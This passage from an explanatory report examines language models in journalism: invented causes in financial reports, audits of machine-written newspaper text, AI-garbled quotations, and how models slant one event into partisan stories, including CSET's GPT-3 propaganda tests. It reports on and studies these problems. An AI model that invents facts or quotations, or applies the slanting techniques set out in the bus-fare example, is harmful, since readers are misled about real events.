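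Some of the errors were obviously impossible. One report placed a decline in late September and early October 2023 after a peak in mid-December of the same year. Others cited a 200-day moving average, a common indicator that was not in the input. The experts also noticed that the reports tended to focus on rises and avoid low points, though the study did not measure how often.

The models' explanations of market movements came from their training data. One report attributed the market's recovery in 2020 partly to government stimulus, a reasonable claim that was not in the price data. As the data approached and passed the end of GPT-4o's training period, the model offered fewer outside causes and used words such as "potentially" more often. This is better than inventing causes, but news is more recent than the training data, so a news agency gets less explanation of the events it needs to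 cover.

One way to reduce invented causes is to give the model source material on possible causes along with the prices. Kosai, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Financial News Articles*, imitate the routine of a financial journalist. Their system takes three days of price movements together with news articles and company disclosures, extracts possible reasons for the movement, and writes the article from the price data and those reasons. If Merrowby had announced a rise in the price of copper wire along with its results, such a system could report the company's explanation, and software could check that the explanation appears in the announcement. That check wouldn't establish whether copper really caused the fall in profit, so the safest wording would attribute the explanation to the company.

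Kosai and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an AI judge can replace human readers in scoring such articles for factual and causal consistency. Other studies give reason for caution. In the J.P. Morgan study, the AI judge's consistency scores correlated only weakly with the experts' (0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking). Kochelka and colleagues compared several judges with human annotators on texts set aside for the purpose. The judge they chose, Kimi K3, gave exactly the same score as the annotators 71% of the time. A judge from DeepSeek did so 48% of the time and made the effect of altered facts look three to four times as large. A figure such as "98% faithful" therefore depends partly on who or what did the scoring.

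The J.P. Morgan researchers returned to the subject in *Systematic Multi-Aspect Evaluation of Time Series-Based Report Generation* (Fons, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026). They concluded that language models can write high-quality analyst reports and that larger models write better ones, but even the larger models need human oversight and can still get the order of events wrong. None of these tests used the strongest commercial models of late 2026 to write the stories, and those models would probably do better.

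### A small error rate over thousands of stories

Even a very accurate system will produce many faulty stories if it writes enough. Suppose each story contains 12 facts, each fact is right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that a whole story is correct is 0.99 to the 12th power, or about 0.886, so about 11% of stories contain at least one error. At the Associated Press's 2015 volume of some 3,500 earnings stories a quarter, roughly 400 would be faulty.

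| Each fact is right | Stories with an error | Out of 3,500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% of the time | 11.4% | about 400 |
| 99.9% of the time | 1.2% | about 42 |
| 99.99% of the time | 0.12% | about 4 |

The Associated Press said that about 1% of the stories produced by its template system contained errors. To match that rate, a language model writing a story with 12 facts would have to get each fact right about 99.92% of the time.

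Errors often come in clusters, although it is convenient to assume they are independent. If the program reads the wrong column, for example, every number in the story may be wrong. If the 12 facts in a story were always all right or all wrong together, a 99% success rate per fact would give only 35 faulty stories in 3,500, but every fact in those 35 would be wrong. If no story ever had more than one error, 420 would be faulty. The true figure for a given system lies between these two, and can be estimated only by checking a sample of its stories.

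Automatic checks can greatly reduce the number of faulty stories. A check that caught nine in ten of the wrong facts would take the system from the first row of the table to the second, from about 400 faulty stories to about 42. But it would catch nearly all the swapped digits, so a larger share of the remaining errors would be invented causes, misleading descriptions and omissions. An editor skimming for wrong numbers would probably miss these too.

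## How much newspaper text is machine-written, and how accurate it is

Language models probably wrote at least part of about 9% of the articles that American newspapers put online in the summer of 2025. The figure is an estimate because published articles don't include the prompts or data behind them. Auditors have to infer from the wording whether a machine wrote a story, usually with software called a detector. People check separately whether the story is true, and still do most of that work by hand.

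### An audit of 1,528 newspapers

The 9% comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They started with a list of 6,175 newspaper websites and kept the 1,528 that were reachable and had a working RSS feed, a machine-readable list of a site's latest articles. About twice a week from June 15 to September 15, 2025, their software downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each site, 186,507 in all. They ran every article through Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a text into segments, scores each one and labels the whole text human-written, mixed or AI-generated.

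Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed. Together that is 17,059 articles, or 9.1%, but they were very unevenly spread.

| Group of articles | Share flagged as mixed or AI-generated |
| --- | --- |
| Papers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Papers with a circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| Articles in English | 8.0% |
| Articles in other languages | 31.0% |
| Advance Publications, weather | 81% |
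| Boone Newsmedia, science and technology | 67.7% |
| CherryRoad Media, sport | 37.8% |
| Lee Enterprises, foreign policy | 15.4% |

Weather had the highest figure of any topic, at 27.7%, followed by science and technology (16.1%) and health (11.7%). Crime was at 5.2% and war at 4.3%. Russell and colleagues describe the weather figure as an average AI likelihood, meaning the detector's score from 0 to 100 averaged over all weather stories. This average can differ from the share of weather stories flagged, though the two will be close if most scores are near 0 or 100.

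Weather's place at the top is unsurprising, since people have long automated weather stories. But these made up only 0.76% of the collection, or about 1,400 articles. Even if Pangram flagged 28% of them, that would be roughly 400 of the 17,059 articles it flagged. So nearly all the machine-written text it found was in other kinds of stories, including many that nobody could write from a table of data.

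Much of the weather figure may also come from one company, Advance Publications, which owns cleveland.com, al.com and other large local news sites and shares articles among them. Its byline "Advance Local Weather Alerts" appears 404 times just among the articles that Russell and colleagues identified as near-copies of one another.

A minority of small papers with very high rates widens the gap between small and large papers. When the researchers worked out a separate percentage for each paper, the smaller papers averaged 8.5%, but half of them were below 3%. The comparison covers only the 55% of articles that the researchers could match to circulation records, and only 24 papers in it had a circulation above 100,000.

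Ownership seems to matter more. Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, which own many small papers, both had rates above 15%. Hearst and Nash Holdings, the owner of The Washington Post, were below 1%. Figures for a single owner on a single topic are less reliable than the overall rates, since they can rest on as few as five articles.

Most of the foreign-language articles were in Spanish. Their rate may be high because papers translate their English stories by machine and the detector flags the translations. Russell and colleagues tested this by having OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. On average, Pangram rated the translations as less machine-written than the originals. Of the 100 human-written articles in the test, only four changed to a machine label when translated into Spanish. That is far too few to explain a rate of 31%, although other translation software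 might behave differently.

Between June and September 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal as containing machine-written text, compared with 0.7% of their news articles. Guest contributors such as politicians and executives wrote most of the flagged opinion pieces. Pangram flagged less than 0.5% of the pieces by the papers' regular columnists.

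### Could the detector have produced these numbers?

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly labels as machine-written. Pangram's *Is AI Writing the News?* cites a University of Chicago study that put Pangram's rate on news at 0.08%. If people had written all 186,507 articles, a detector with that rate would have flagged about 150 of them, but Pangram flagged more than a hundred times as many.

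Some of the audit's authors work for Pangram Labs, but they also ran a check that anyone can follow. Hardly any newspaper writers were using language models before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Pangram flagged five (0.10%) of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022. Given the sample size, the true rate of false flags could plausibly be as high as 0.23%, which would mean about 430 false flags in the main collection, or under 3% of all flags there.

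The researchers also collected the older work of ten reporters who had several flagged articles in 2025. Pangram flagged almost nothing they had written before ChatGPT, then 15.7% of their articles in 2023, 36.1% in 2024 and 40.4% in 2025. If the detector were simply reacting to the way these reporters write, it should have flagged their early work too. (The researchers chose the ten because of their flagged articles, so the 40% says nothing about reporters in general.)

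Russell and colleagues used GPTZero, a competing detector, to check 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated. GPTZero classified 108 of them as human-written. It may have missed machine-written text, or Pangram may have flagged too much; the comparison doesn't show which. Counting only articles that both detectors flagged would lower the AI-generated share from 5.2% to about 4%.

These checks are weakest for the most routine stories. Opinion pieces are very different from weather bulletins, and the audit includes no test on text from a template system. A detector trained to recognise language models might flag a bulletin assembled from stock sentences, even though no language model wrote it. So the overall 9% is fairly solid, but the weather figure might include some template text of the kind that newspapers have printed for years.

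### What a flag leaves open

A mixed label doesn't show what the model did. A reporter might have written the whole story and asked a model to smooth three paragraphs, or a model might have drafted it before an editor rewrote the opening. Russell and colleagues also counted Pangram's "possibly AI" and "likely AI" labels as mixed, along with texts in which the detector found both human and machine writing. Some of the 3.9% are therefore uncertain verdicts rather than evidence of joint authorship.

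A flag also doesn't identify who used the model. Small papers print a lot of outside material, much of which is now machine-written. Aerts (2026), in *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, reports for Pangram Labs that 48% of the releases on PR Newswire, the largest American distributor, contained AI text in June 2026, about double the rate a year earlier. A paper that reprints one of those containing AI text will be flagged even if nobody on its staff has used a model. Quotations can have the same effect. The Calexico Chronicle, a California paper, ran a story that Pangram labelled human-written except for a quotation about shade trees at schools, which the source had probably produced with a model and sent in.

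The collection omits newspapers that have no RSS feed and those that exist only in print. An article that a chain republishes on twenty sites can count twenty times. At least one of the newspapers included, the Argonaut, consisted entirely of AI-generated articles under the names of invented reporters. The percentages are not weighted by readership, so a story in a small weekly counts as much as one in a national daily.

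Detectors probably also miss some machine-drafted text, because a writer who thoroughly rewrites a model's draft may leave nothing to detect.

### How often the flagged articles were wrong

Russell and colleagues manually reviewed 100 articles labeled AI-generated and 100 labeled human-written. They report that 41% of the AI-generated articles contained at least one hallucination, compared with 5% of the human-written ones. The plausible range is roughly 32% to 51% for the first group and 2% to 11% for the second, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

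The paper does not describe how the researchers picked the 200 articles for review, or whether the checkers knew each article's label. Both could greatly affect the results. A checker who expects an article to be full of inventions will probably look harder for them. If the AI-generated articles came mostly from small newspapers and the human-written ones from larger newspapers, part of the gap would reflect the number of editors rather than the use of a model. The researchers say that they did no large-scale evaluation of factual accuracy.

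They also counted any factual inaccuracy as a hallucination, though people make such errors too. One article in the Los Angeles Sentinel claimed that 52% of adult women in the country were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, when the true figure was 19%. The sentence begins "We know that" and reads like something a speaker said at an event. If so, the speaker may have made the error and the article may have reported it faithfully. An error in The Advocate-Messenger is less likely to be a person's. In an article about its own history, the newspaper wrote that it appeared in print five days a week, when it appears twice a week.

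If both samples were typical of the whole collection, about 4,000 of its AI-generated articles and about 8,500 of its human-written ones would contain an error. An AI-generated article would be much more likely to contain an error, but people wrote far more articles.

None of the published examples is a forecast, an earnings report or a match result. The 41% figure therefore can't be applied to routine news, where the software works from data and the errors are more often wrong sums and swapped names.

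### Three failures, and what wrote them

The best-known failure in automated sports news involved a service called Lede AI, which did not use a language model. In August 2023 papers owned by Gannett, the largest American newspaper company, published dozens of high-school match reports that the service had built from box scores, according to Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023). A Columbus Dispatch report on Worthington Christian's 2–1 soccer win over Westerville North printed the names of two empty data fields in place of the teams' mascots, as Duffy recounts in *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles*. Readers also found stories that described a game as a "close encounter of the athletic kind". Gannett paused the project within weeks.

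Jay Allred, Lede AI's co-founder, explained the system in On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*. The software sorted each game into a scenario, such as a blowout or a comeback, and filled in a template for it. People had written every phrase, including the embarrassing one. The empty fields support this account, since a language model doesn't write by filling in named slots. Allred blamed them on bugs in code written specially for Gannett. The interviewer pointed out that the embarrassing phrase, or something like it, had appeared in more than 140 articles that year on Allred's own news site, and Allred agreed that it had been in the system for years. The scores were apparently right, and the problem was the stock phrases, which nobody had imagined reading hundreds of times.

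A Turkish newspaper's error in January 2026 looks more like the work of a language model. Before Fenerbahçe played Aston Villa, the newspaper printed a Fenerbahçe line-up that included players who had already left the club. Ozdemir (2026), in *From Perceptions to Evidence*, asked ChatGPT for a Fenerbahçe line-up and got almost the same list. A model that didn't look up the current squad would make this mistake, because its training data is full of last year's team. But the newspaper could also have used an old list, and nobody has shown that it used ChatGPT.

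The third case is a report in Florida's Suncoast News on a meeting of a local Board of Commissioners. Russell and colleagues compared it with the transcript and could not find most of its quotations there. Many were close to something a speaker had said, but in different words. A template system couldn't have written the story, because a meeting doesn't produce a table of data. Pangram labelled it AI-generated, and rewording a speaker is typical of a model asked to summarise a recording or a set of notes. A careless reporter can do the same, so the conclusion that a language model wrote the story is also an inference, though a stronger one than for the line-up.

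Large newspapers have made the same mistake. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such incidents by the trade publication Press Gazette, lists a case in which The New York Times quoted the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre using words he had not said, which came from an AI-generated summary of his views.

### Turkey, and the figures since 2025

Ozdemir estimated how much text was machine-written in three large Turkish newspapers, one pro-government, one pro-opposition and one in between. He had ChatGPT rewrite about 1,800 articles from 2021, keeping the facts and the length, and trained a classifier to tell the rewrites from the originals. He then applied it to about 300 articles per paper per year from 2023 to 2026. The classifier labelled about 2.5% of them as rewritten by a model. The share ranged from 1.3% to 3.6% and showed no clear trend.

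This is weak evidence that the papers used language models at all. The classifier was wrong on about 2% of its test articles, so it might have flagged nearly as many if people had written everything. Ozdemir doesn't report testing it on pre-ChatGPT articles it had not seen, which would have helped to settle the question. The American audit did such a check, and only five of 5,029 opinion pieces were flagged. The flat trend is also odd, because use of language models grew enormously between 2023 and 2026 and a classifier that detected it should show some increase. But the classifier was trained on rewrites by a single recent version of ChatGPT, so it may have missed text from other models. The true share could be close to zero or well above 2.5%.

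There is no newer overall figure for the United States comparable to the 9%. The audit's website, AI News Audit (2025), added articles up to June 12, 2026 and rescored the whole collection with a newer version of Pangram, but the announcement gave no updated share. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) included 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from November 2026, and Pangram labelled 812 of them human-written. The remaining 19% does not show that the machine-written share doubled in a little over a year, because the researchers assembled the articles to compare detectors on fresh text, not to represent American newspapers, and used a later version of Pangram on a different mix of articles. The share has probably grown, given what has happened to press releases, but it is unknown by how much.

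### Who tells the reader

Newspapers almost never disclose this use of AI. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed that AI had been involved. Pangram reports that in an earlier check of 100 articles, the few disclosures were all on environmental stories such as weather forecasts and air-quality alerts, where the use of AI probably matters least to readers.

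The researchers found no published AI policy at 186 of the 200 newspapers in the sample. Twelve allowed AI under conditions; one policy the researchers quote requires journalists to verify the material and disclose its use. Two, the New York Post and the student-run Michigan Daily, prohibited AI. Every newspaper in the sample had at least one flagged article, so at those two, either somebody broke the rule, the text came from outside, or the detector was wrong.

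The Wall Street Journal defended a billionaire's use of AI to write an opinion piece, saying that it did not breach the paper's standards, according to an August 2026 Washington Post article cited in *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026). *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports a journalist's accusation that Cleveland.com put her name on an article from its AI "Express Desk" without her knowledge, while she was on her honeymoon. If that is true, the site misled readers about who wrote the story, which is worse than leaving out an AI label.

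Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Anyone who uses an AI system to generate or alter such text must disclose that it is artificial. Under the Act, this duty applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act. Its proposal would give makers of existing AI systems more time to start marking their output in a machine-readable way, but would not give publishers more time.

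The duty has a large exemption. A publisher needs no label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. Practically every newspaper has a publisher who holds that responsibility, so in practice the exemption depends on whether anyone reviewed the story. For example, a paper can publish a language model's report on a company's results without a label if an editor has read and approved it, but must add one if the system publishes the report automatically.

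Template systems probably fall outside the rule. The Act defines an AI system by its ability to infer how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Gannett's match reports would therefore not have needed a label in Europe, even though Gannett seems to have published some of them without an editor reading them first.

A decent argument for the exemption is that an editor who checks a story answers for its mistakes, however it was drafted, and that a label on every article a model had touched would soon mean very little. The argument against it is that readers can't tell whether an editor reviewed a story, or how carefully. Even if Article 50 had applied to the audited American papers, nobody could tell from the published text which of the 193 undisclosed articles broke it.

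The article sets no minimum for how careful a review must be, and newsrooms have less and less time for one. One AI-assisted reporter now produces most of the business news site Quartz, publishing more than 50 stories a day (Waugh, 2026, *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*). In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes to write and review each one. The newspaper chain McClatchy, which is turning to AI content, cut staff across its 30 papers in September 2026. It laid off ten of the 18 reporters and three of the four editors at the Idaho Statesman (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*).

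## Partisan versions of one event

A language model can turn one set of facts into two news stories that favour opposite sides, without putting a false sentence in either. Current models can do this from a one-line instruction. The effect is easiest to see with an event small enough that all the relevant facts fit in a short list.

### One vote, three stories

Suppose the council of Port Ellery, a fictional city, votes to raise bus fares. These are the facts.

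- On Tuesday the council voted 5 to 4 to raise a single fare from $2.00 to $2.50 from January. The last rise was nine years ago.
- The bus service has a $6 million gap in its budget. It sells 12 million rides a year, so an extra 50 cents a ride will close the gap if nobody stops riding.
- The service had planned to end six evening routes if the gap stayed open. It will now keep them.
- Of the 31 residents who spoke at the meeting, 27 opposed the rise.
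- In May the council approved a $9 million renovation of city hall, which a separate building fund will pay for.

A model with these facts, two real quotations from the meeting and an instruction to favour the council might write this.

> Evening buses saved as council closes $6 million gap
>
> Port Ellery will keep six evening bus routes after the city council voted on Tuesday to close a $6 million gap in the bus budget. "These buses get nurses home," said Carla Whitt, who runs the service. A single fare will go from $2.00 to $2.50 in January, the first change in nine years. The vote was 5 to 4.

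With an instruction to favour the opponents, it might write this.

> Bus riders hit with 25% fare hike
>
> Bus riders in Port Ellery will pay 25% more from January after the city council pushed through a fare hike by a single vote. Of the 31 residents who spoke at Tuesday's meeting, 27 opposed it. "That's $5 a week out of my pay," said Joan Pruett, who commutes by bus. In May the same council approved a $9 million renovation of city hall.

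Every sentence in both stories is true. A false version needs only a new ending to the hostile one.

> The money will help pay for a $9 million renovation of city hall, which the same council approved in May.

The two true stories differ in at least six ways.

| Operation | Supportive story | Hostile story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | Omits the 27 opponents | Omits the budget gap and the evening routes |
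| Order | Opens with the routes and ends with the close vote | Opens with the higher price and the close vote |
| Headline | What riders keep | What riders pay |
| Choice of source | The head of the bus service | A rider |
| Wording | "will go from $2.00 to $2.50" | "25%", "hike", "pushed through" |
| Implied cause | Only a fare rise could save the routes | City hall is the reason fares are going up |

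Human editors have always had these tools. *You Are What You Read* (2026), a collection of Hindi political news labelled for bias, lists several, including quoting only one party's spokespeople, picking convenient statistics and putting the preferred conclusion first. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that order matters even within a sentence. "Fares will rise, but the evening buses will stay" makes the council look better than "The evening buses will stay, but fares will rise".

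A fact-checker would compare each sentence with the minutes and the budget. Both true stories would pass, but the false one would fail because the budget shows the fare money going to the buses and a different fund paying for city hall.

The fact-checker could fairly complain that the hostile story never mentions the budget gap, but that complaint concerns the editor's judgment. A four-sentence story has to leave something out, and the supportive one leaves out the 27 angry residents. Many readers of the hostile story would probably believe that their fares were paying for city hall, which is what the false version states.

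### From naming an outlet to giving an instruction

Early systems controlled slant indirectly. GROVER, a model that Rowan Zellers and colleagues presented in 2019, wrote articles to match an outlet, a date, an author and a headline. Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Viable Threat on News Reading*, explain the method. GROVER treats an article as five fields and learns how they occur together, which in mathematical terms is the joint probability

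P(domain, date, authors, headline, body),

where the domain is the outlet's web address. To get a story, the user fills in the first four fields and adds a marker that opens the body. The model then writes until it produces the marker that closes the body. It is sampling from P(body | domain, date, authors, headline), the probability of each possible body given the other four fields.

Someone could give GROVER the headline "Port Ellery raises bus fares" twice, once with CNN's web address and once with Breitbart's, and get two stories, each roughly in the manner of that outlet. The stories could differ in more than politics, because GROVER also learns each outlet's favourite subjects and style. It would also have to invent any vote count, since none of the input fields contains one. In one of Gupta and colleagues' examples, a version of GROVER received a CNN headline about Donald Trump leaving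 reporters behind to play golf, along with a date and a reporter's name. It added a golf course in New Jersey, a trip to New York and a list of earlier rounds.

A more direct method is fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a narrower set of texts. A model fine-tuned on articles from one political side tends to write like that side, whatever the headline. Gupta and colleagues did this with GPT-2, the OpenAI model that preceded GPT-3.

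The wording of the prompt also affects the slant, even when nobody intends it to. Patel and Pavlick (2021), in *Was it “said” or was it “claimed”?*, took 11,735 Wikipedia sentences that editors had judged biased, along with the neutral sentences that replaced them. Often only one word differed, such as "claimed" in place of "said". They had GPT-2 continue both versions. After the biased sentences, 5.0% of the model's words were positive and 4.9% were negative, compared with 4.0% and 3.8% after the neutral ones. Even the smallest model they tried responded to the difference. The effect was modest, and it made the text more emotional in both directions instead of pushing it to one side. But a model asked to continue a slanted source may pick up some of its tone.

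Models trained to follow instructions made it much easier to produce partisan versions of an event. The user can now supply the facts, name the side to favour and forbid any additions, without first collecting thousands of partisan articles.

### Two models trained on left and right news

Gupta and colleagues started with 139,668 articles from 15 American news sources. A program from the website The Bipartisan Press scored each article from −42 to +42, with negative scores for left-leaning articles and positive scores for right-leaning ones. It classified 90,664 articles as left-leaning and 49,004 as right-leaning. The researchers held back 5,000 articles from each group for testing and fine-tuned a separate small GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, on the rest of each group. They then prompted the models with text from real articles and generated 5,000 articles for each side. They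 also fine-tuned GROVER on the same split.

Eighty people judged the fluency of the results. Each saw ten pairs of excerpts, with one excerpt in each pair written by a person and the other by a machine, and had to pick the human one. They picked the machine's excerpt 49% of the time when it came from GPT-2 and 46% of the time when it came from GROVER. Guessing would give 50%, so the readers could hardly tell the difference. But each excerpt was only three or four sentences long, which helps a model that tends to become incoherent in longer passages. The researchers had also told the readers to ignore whether the text was true.

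Twenty-four of the 80 then each read ten machine-written excerpts and marked the bias of each as "left", "right" or "can't say". They chose a side 92% of the time, and their answers matched the automatic score in 63% of all judgments (about 151 of 240). When they chose a side, roughly 68% of their answers matched, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. These figures suggest that readers often saw a slant but disagreed with the automatic score in nearly a third of the cases where they picked a side. That is a weaker result than Gupta and colleagues report in their summary, which concludes that readers can easily identify the bias.

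It is hard to know whether the readers or the program was right in those cases. The readers had only brief training, and the same program sorted the training articles, rated the finished ones and supplied the correct answers for the readers' test. If it classified articles by some feature unrelated to politics, the models would have learned that feature and then scored well for reproducing it. The researchers call their reliance on the program a major limitation. They also found that the words that most clearly separated the two groups of articles were names, such as Netanyahu and Ivanka Trump. A program could do fairly well at this task by identifying whom an article is about, without detecting how the article treats them.

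The more basic problem is that the models changed the facts. In one prompt, Trump told farmers at a White House meeting that he would try to keep his immigration policies from harming the farm industry. The right-leaning model moved the meeting to San Jose, changed "farm industry" to "economy" and added a garbled clause about 25 countries with green cards. Given a prompt about an election-day video by Hillary Clinton's team, the left-leaning model wrote that Trump's campaign "just couldn't do anything better" and that somebody had posted the video in reaction to Trump's comments.

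Gupta and colleagues showed that small, freely available models could produce fluent text with a partisan slant. But the events changed along with the slant, as if the hostile story in the bus example had moved the vote to another city. The study therefore did not show that a model could retell one event from two sides.

### Georgetown's test of rewriting the news

In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, one of the first broad tests of a language model as a tool for propaganda. OpenAI had given the researchers free access to GPT-3, and they tried it on six tasks.

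| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | CSET's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a prompt such as a headline | Good, and more consistent after fine-tuning |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten to fit a chosen worldview | Reasonably good, in a small test |
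| Seeding | New conspiracy stories in the style of QAnon | Good at the style, with unknown effect on followers |
| Wedging | Messages to divide people by race, religion or other traits | Credible within minutes, with a person helping |
| Persuasion | Messages to change opinions on foreign policy | Changed survey answers, with a person choosing the messages |

In the manipulation task, which is the closest to the bus example, researchers had GPT-3 rewrite five Associated Press stories to be strongly for or against one side, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2021). GPT-3 had no prior knowledge of the events in the stories. At least one state-backed website has since used language models for the same kind of rewriting.

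*Disinformation at Scale* (Lohn and Musser, 2021), a conference presentation by two of the Georgetown researchers, shows one of GPT-3's versions next to its source. The Associated Press had reported on January 6, 2021 that Trump did not ask his supporters to disperse after they stormed the Capitol, and described protesters overwhelming the police and delaying the count of electoral votes. GPT-3's version had the headline "President Trump is Rightfully Disappointed". In it, a saddened Trump watches the events, wants his supporters to be peaceful and "understands that passions run deep and people can get carried away".

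The rewrite uses several techniques from the fare stories. The headline contains a judgment, the story opens with Trump instead of the crowd, and a phrase like "carried away" makes the violence sound like a minor lapse. But GPT-3 also added a description of Trump's feelings that was not in the source passage. The rewrite is therefore somewhere between slanted and false, and a fact-checker would have trouble with it because nobody can look up whether he was saddened.

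The evidence that GPT-3 could do this well is limited. CSET itself calls the test small, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the rewritten articles scored lower for authenticity than the originals. GPT-3 also made odd mistakes in long texts. According to Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale*, it referred to "Mayor Trump" in an article about a 2020 protest near the White House. Once the researchers had corrected such errors, most of their colleagues struggled to tell whether a person or a machine had written the article.

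The Next Web's *GPT-3’s ability to ‘write disinformation’ is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) argued that the long articles were useless for deceiving anyone and that the short messages worked only because people picked out the good ones. The second point is right, and CSET had said much the same, since its main conclusion was about a person and a model working together. But it is a rather weak objection to the threat, because choosing the best of ten messages takes much less time than writing one. The first point was partly right about GPT-3 but no longer applies to newer models, which can stay on topic for much longer than a news article requires.

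For CSET's opinion survey, researchers had GPT-3 write short messages for and against withdrawing American troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China, and people selected which ones to use. Dunhill (2021), in *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*, gives the sample as 1,171 Americans, while Infosecurity Magazine gives it as around 1,700. Respondents found the messages at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, and 70% of the time when the messages agreed with their existing views.

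The best-known result, as reported by CSET, is that the share of respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five of these messages. Breaking Defense reports that readers were 50% more likely to oppose sanctions than a control group, and Dunhill mentions a rise of 54%. These numbers can't all describe the same comparison, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

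In SC Magazine's *GPT-3 disinformation campaigns could look increasingly realistic*, the researchers said they could not yet say whether GPT-3 was as convincing as a person, or whether any message containing any argument would have moved people as much. Most respondents had probably not thought hard about sanctions on China before the survey, and Micah Musser, one of the researchers, said nobody knew how long the effect would last. Because the survey tested openly argumentative messages, it provides no evidence on whether the rewritten news articles changed anyone's mind.

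### How well current models slant a story on request

For newer models, the most direct test is *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026). Kennedy, Parker and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 real news articles, in equal numbers from the left, centre and right. Each model summarised every article four times in about 100 tokens (words or word parts), under instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then labelled each summary left, centre or right. The table gives the share of slanted summaries that received the requested label, for six of the models.

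| Model | Left on request | Right on request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 95.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9% | 32.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 6.8% |

When a summary missed its target, Gemini usually labelled it centrist and rarely assigned it to the opposite side. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes most models cautious about partisan language, and that xAI trained Grok to be less cautious. That may explain part of the difference between the commercial models, but it seems less likely to explain the results for Qwen, a small model that may be worse at following the instruction.

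The percentages depend heavily on the judge. In another part of the study, the researchers had all nine models label 12,000 articles as left, centre or right, and compared their labels with those from AllSides, an organisation that rates the politics of news. Gemini's agreement with AllSides was 0.205 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With equal numbers of each label, that means it was right about 47% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Like the other commercial models, it labelled too many articles as centrist.

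A deliberately slanted summary is probably easier to label than an ordinary article, so the judge may have labelled the summaries more accurately. But a judge that favours "centre" will miss mild slant, so the true success rates may be higher than those in the table. The gap between left and right may arise because the models more often avoid writing right-leaning text, or because Gemini is worse at recognising it. Grok's lead over the other models is more reliable, since the same judge scored them all.

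Kennedy and colleagues scored the summaries for slant but did not check whether they stayed true to the articles, so their test does not show whether their models succeeded where Gupta's failed. Current models are good at sticking to a short list of facts and can clearly write partisan text on request, so they can very probably do both at once, as in the two true bus stories. A study that counted false statements and measured slant in the same texts would be better evidence than this inference. The same skill can also be used to make headlines less hostile by rewording them.

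### Slant that nobody asked for

A newsroom that asks a language model for a plain report may also get a slanted one. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (Trhlik and Stenetorp, 2024) tests for this using 2,100 human-written news stories, 300 on each of seven subjects: politics, business, religion, LGBT issues, ecology, guns and, as a control, sport. Each story came with a short summary by a journalist. Nine models each wrote three 250-word articles from every summary: one requested as left-wing, one requested as right-wing and one requested without any mention of politics. This produced 56,700 articles.

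To measure slant, they trained two programs to estimate the probability that an article leans right or left, and averaged the results, because one program tended to err to the left and the other to the right. An article's score is

score = P(right) − P(left),

and the shift is the machine-written article's score minus the score of the human article on the same subject. Suppose the programs give a reporter's story on the bus fares a 30% chance of leaning right and a 25% chance of leaning left. Its score is +0.05. If a model's story gets 15% and 45%, its score is −0.30, and the shift is −0.35, a move to the left.

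With no political instruction, the articles shifted to the left on average, and GPT-4's shifted furthest. Models trained only to predict the next word stayed near the centre, while most of those also trained to follow instructions shifted clearly to the left. When asked for right-wing articles, most models got only as far as the centre. Trhlik and Stenetorp repeated the measurement with language models as judges and found the same general pattern, although the judges were far from perfect. GPT-3.5 labelled 59.8% of a set of test articles correctly, and Llama 2-Chat, a Meta model, rated every model's articles as more right-wing than the other judges did, especially its own.

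Comparing each article with a human one removes any lean that the scoring program applies equally to both. It does not remove errors caused by features found only in the machine-written articles. Models trained to follow instructions have a recognisable style, which is polite and tends to mention everyone affected, and a program trained on real newspapers might score that style as left-wing. One reason to suspect this is that Trhlik and Stenetorp report an average shift to the left whatever the subject, which would include sport. Machine-written sports reports could lean left, but a scoring error seems more likely.

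The models also had to make up most of the content, because the summaries they were given were at most 500 characters long and the finished articles averaged about 1,800. Choosing which experts to quote and what opinions to give them leaves a great deal of room for slant.

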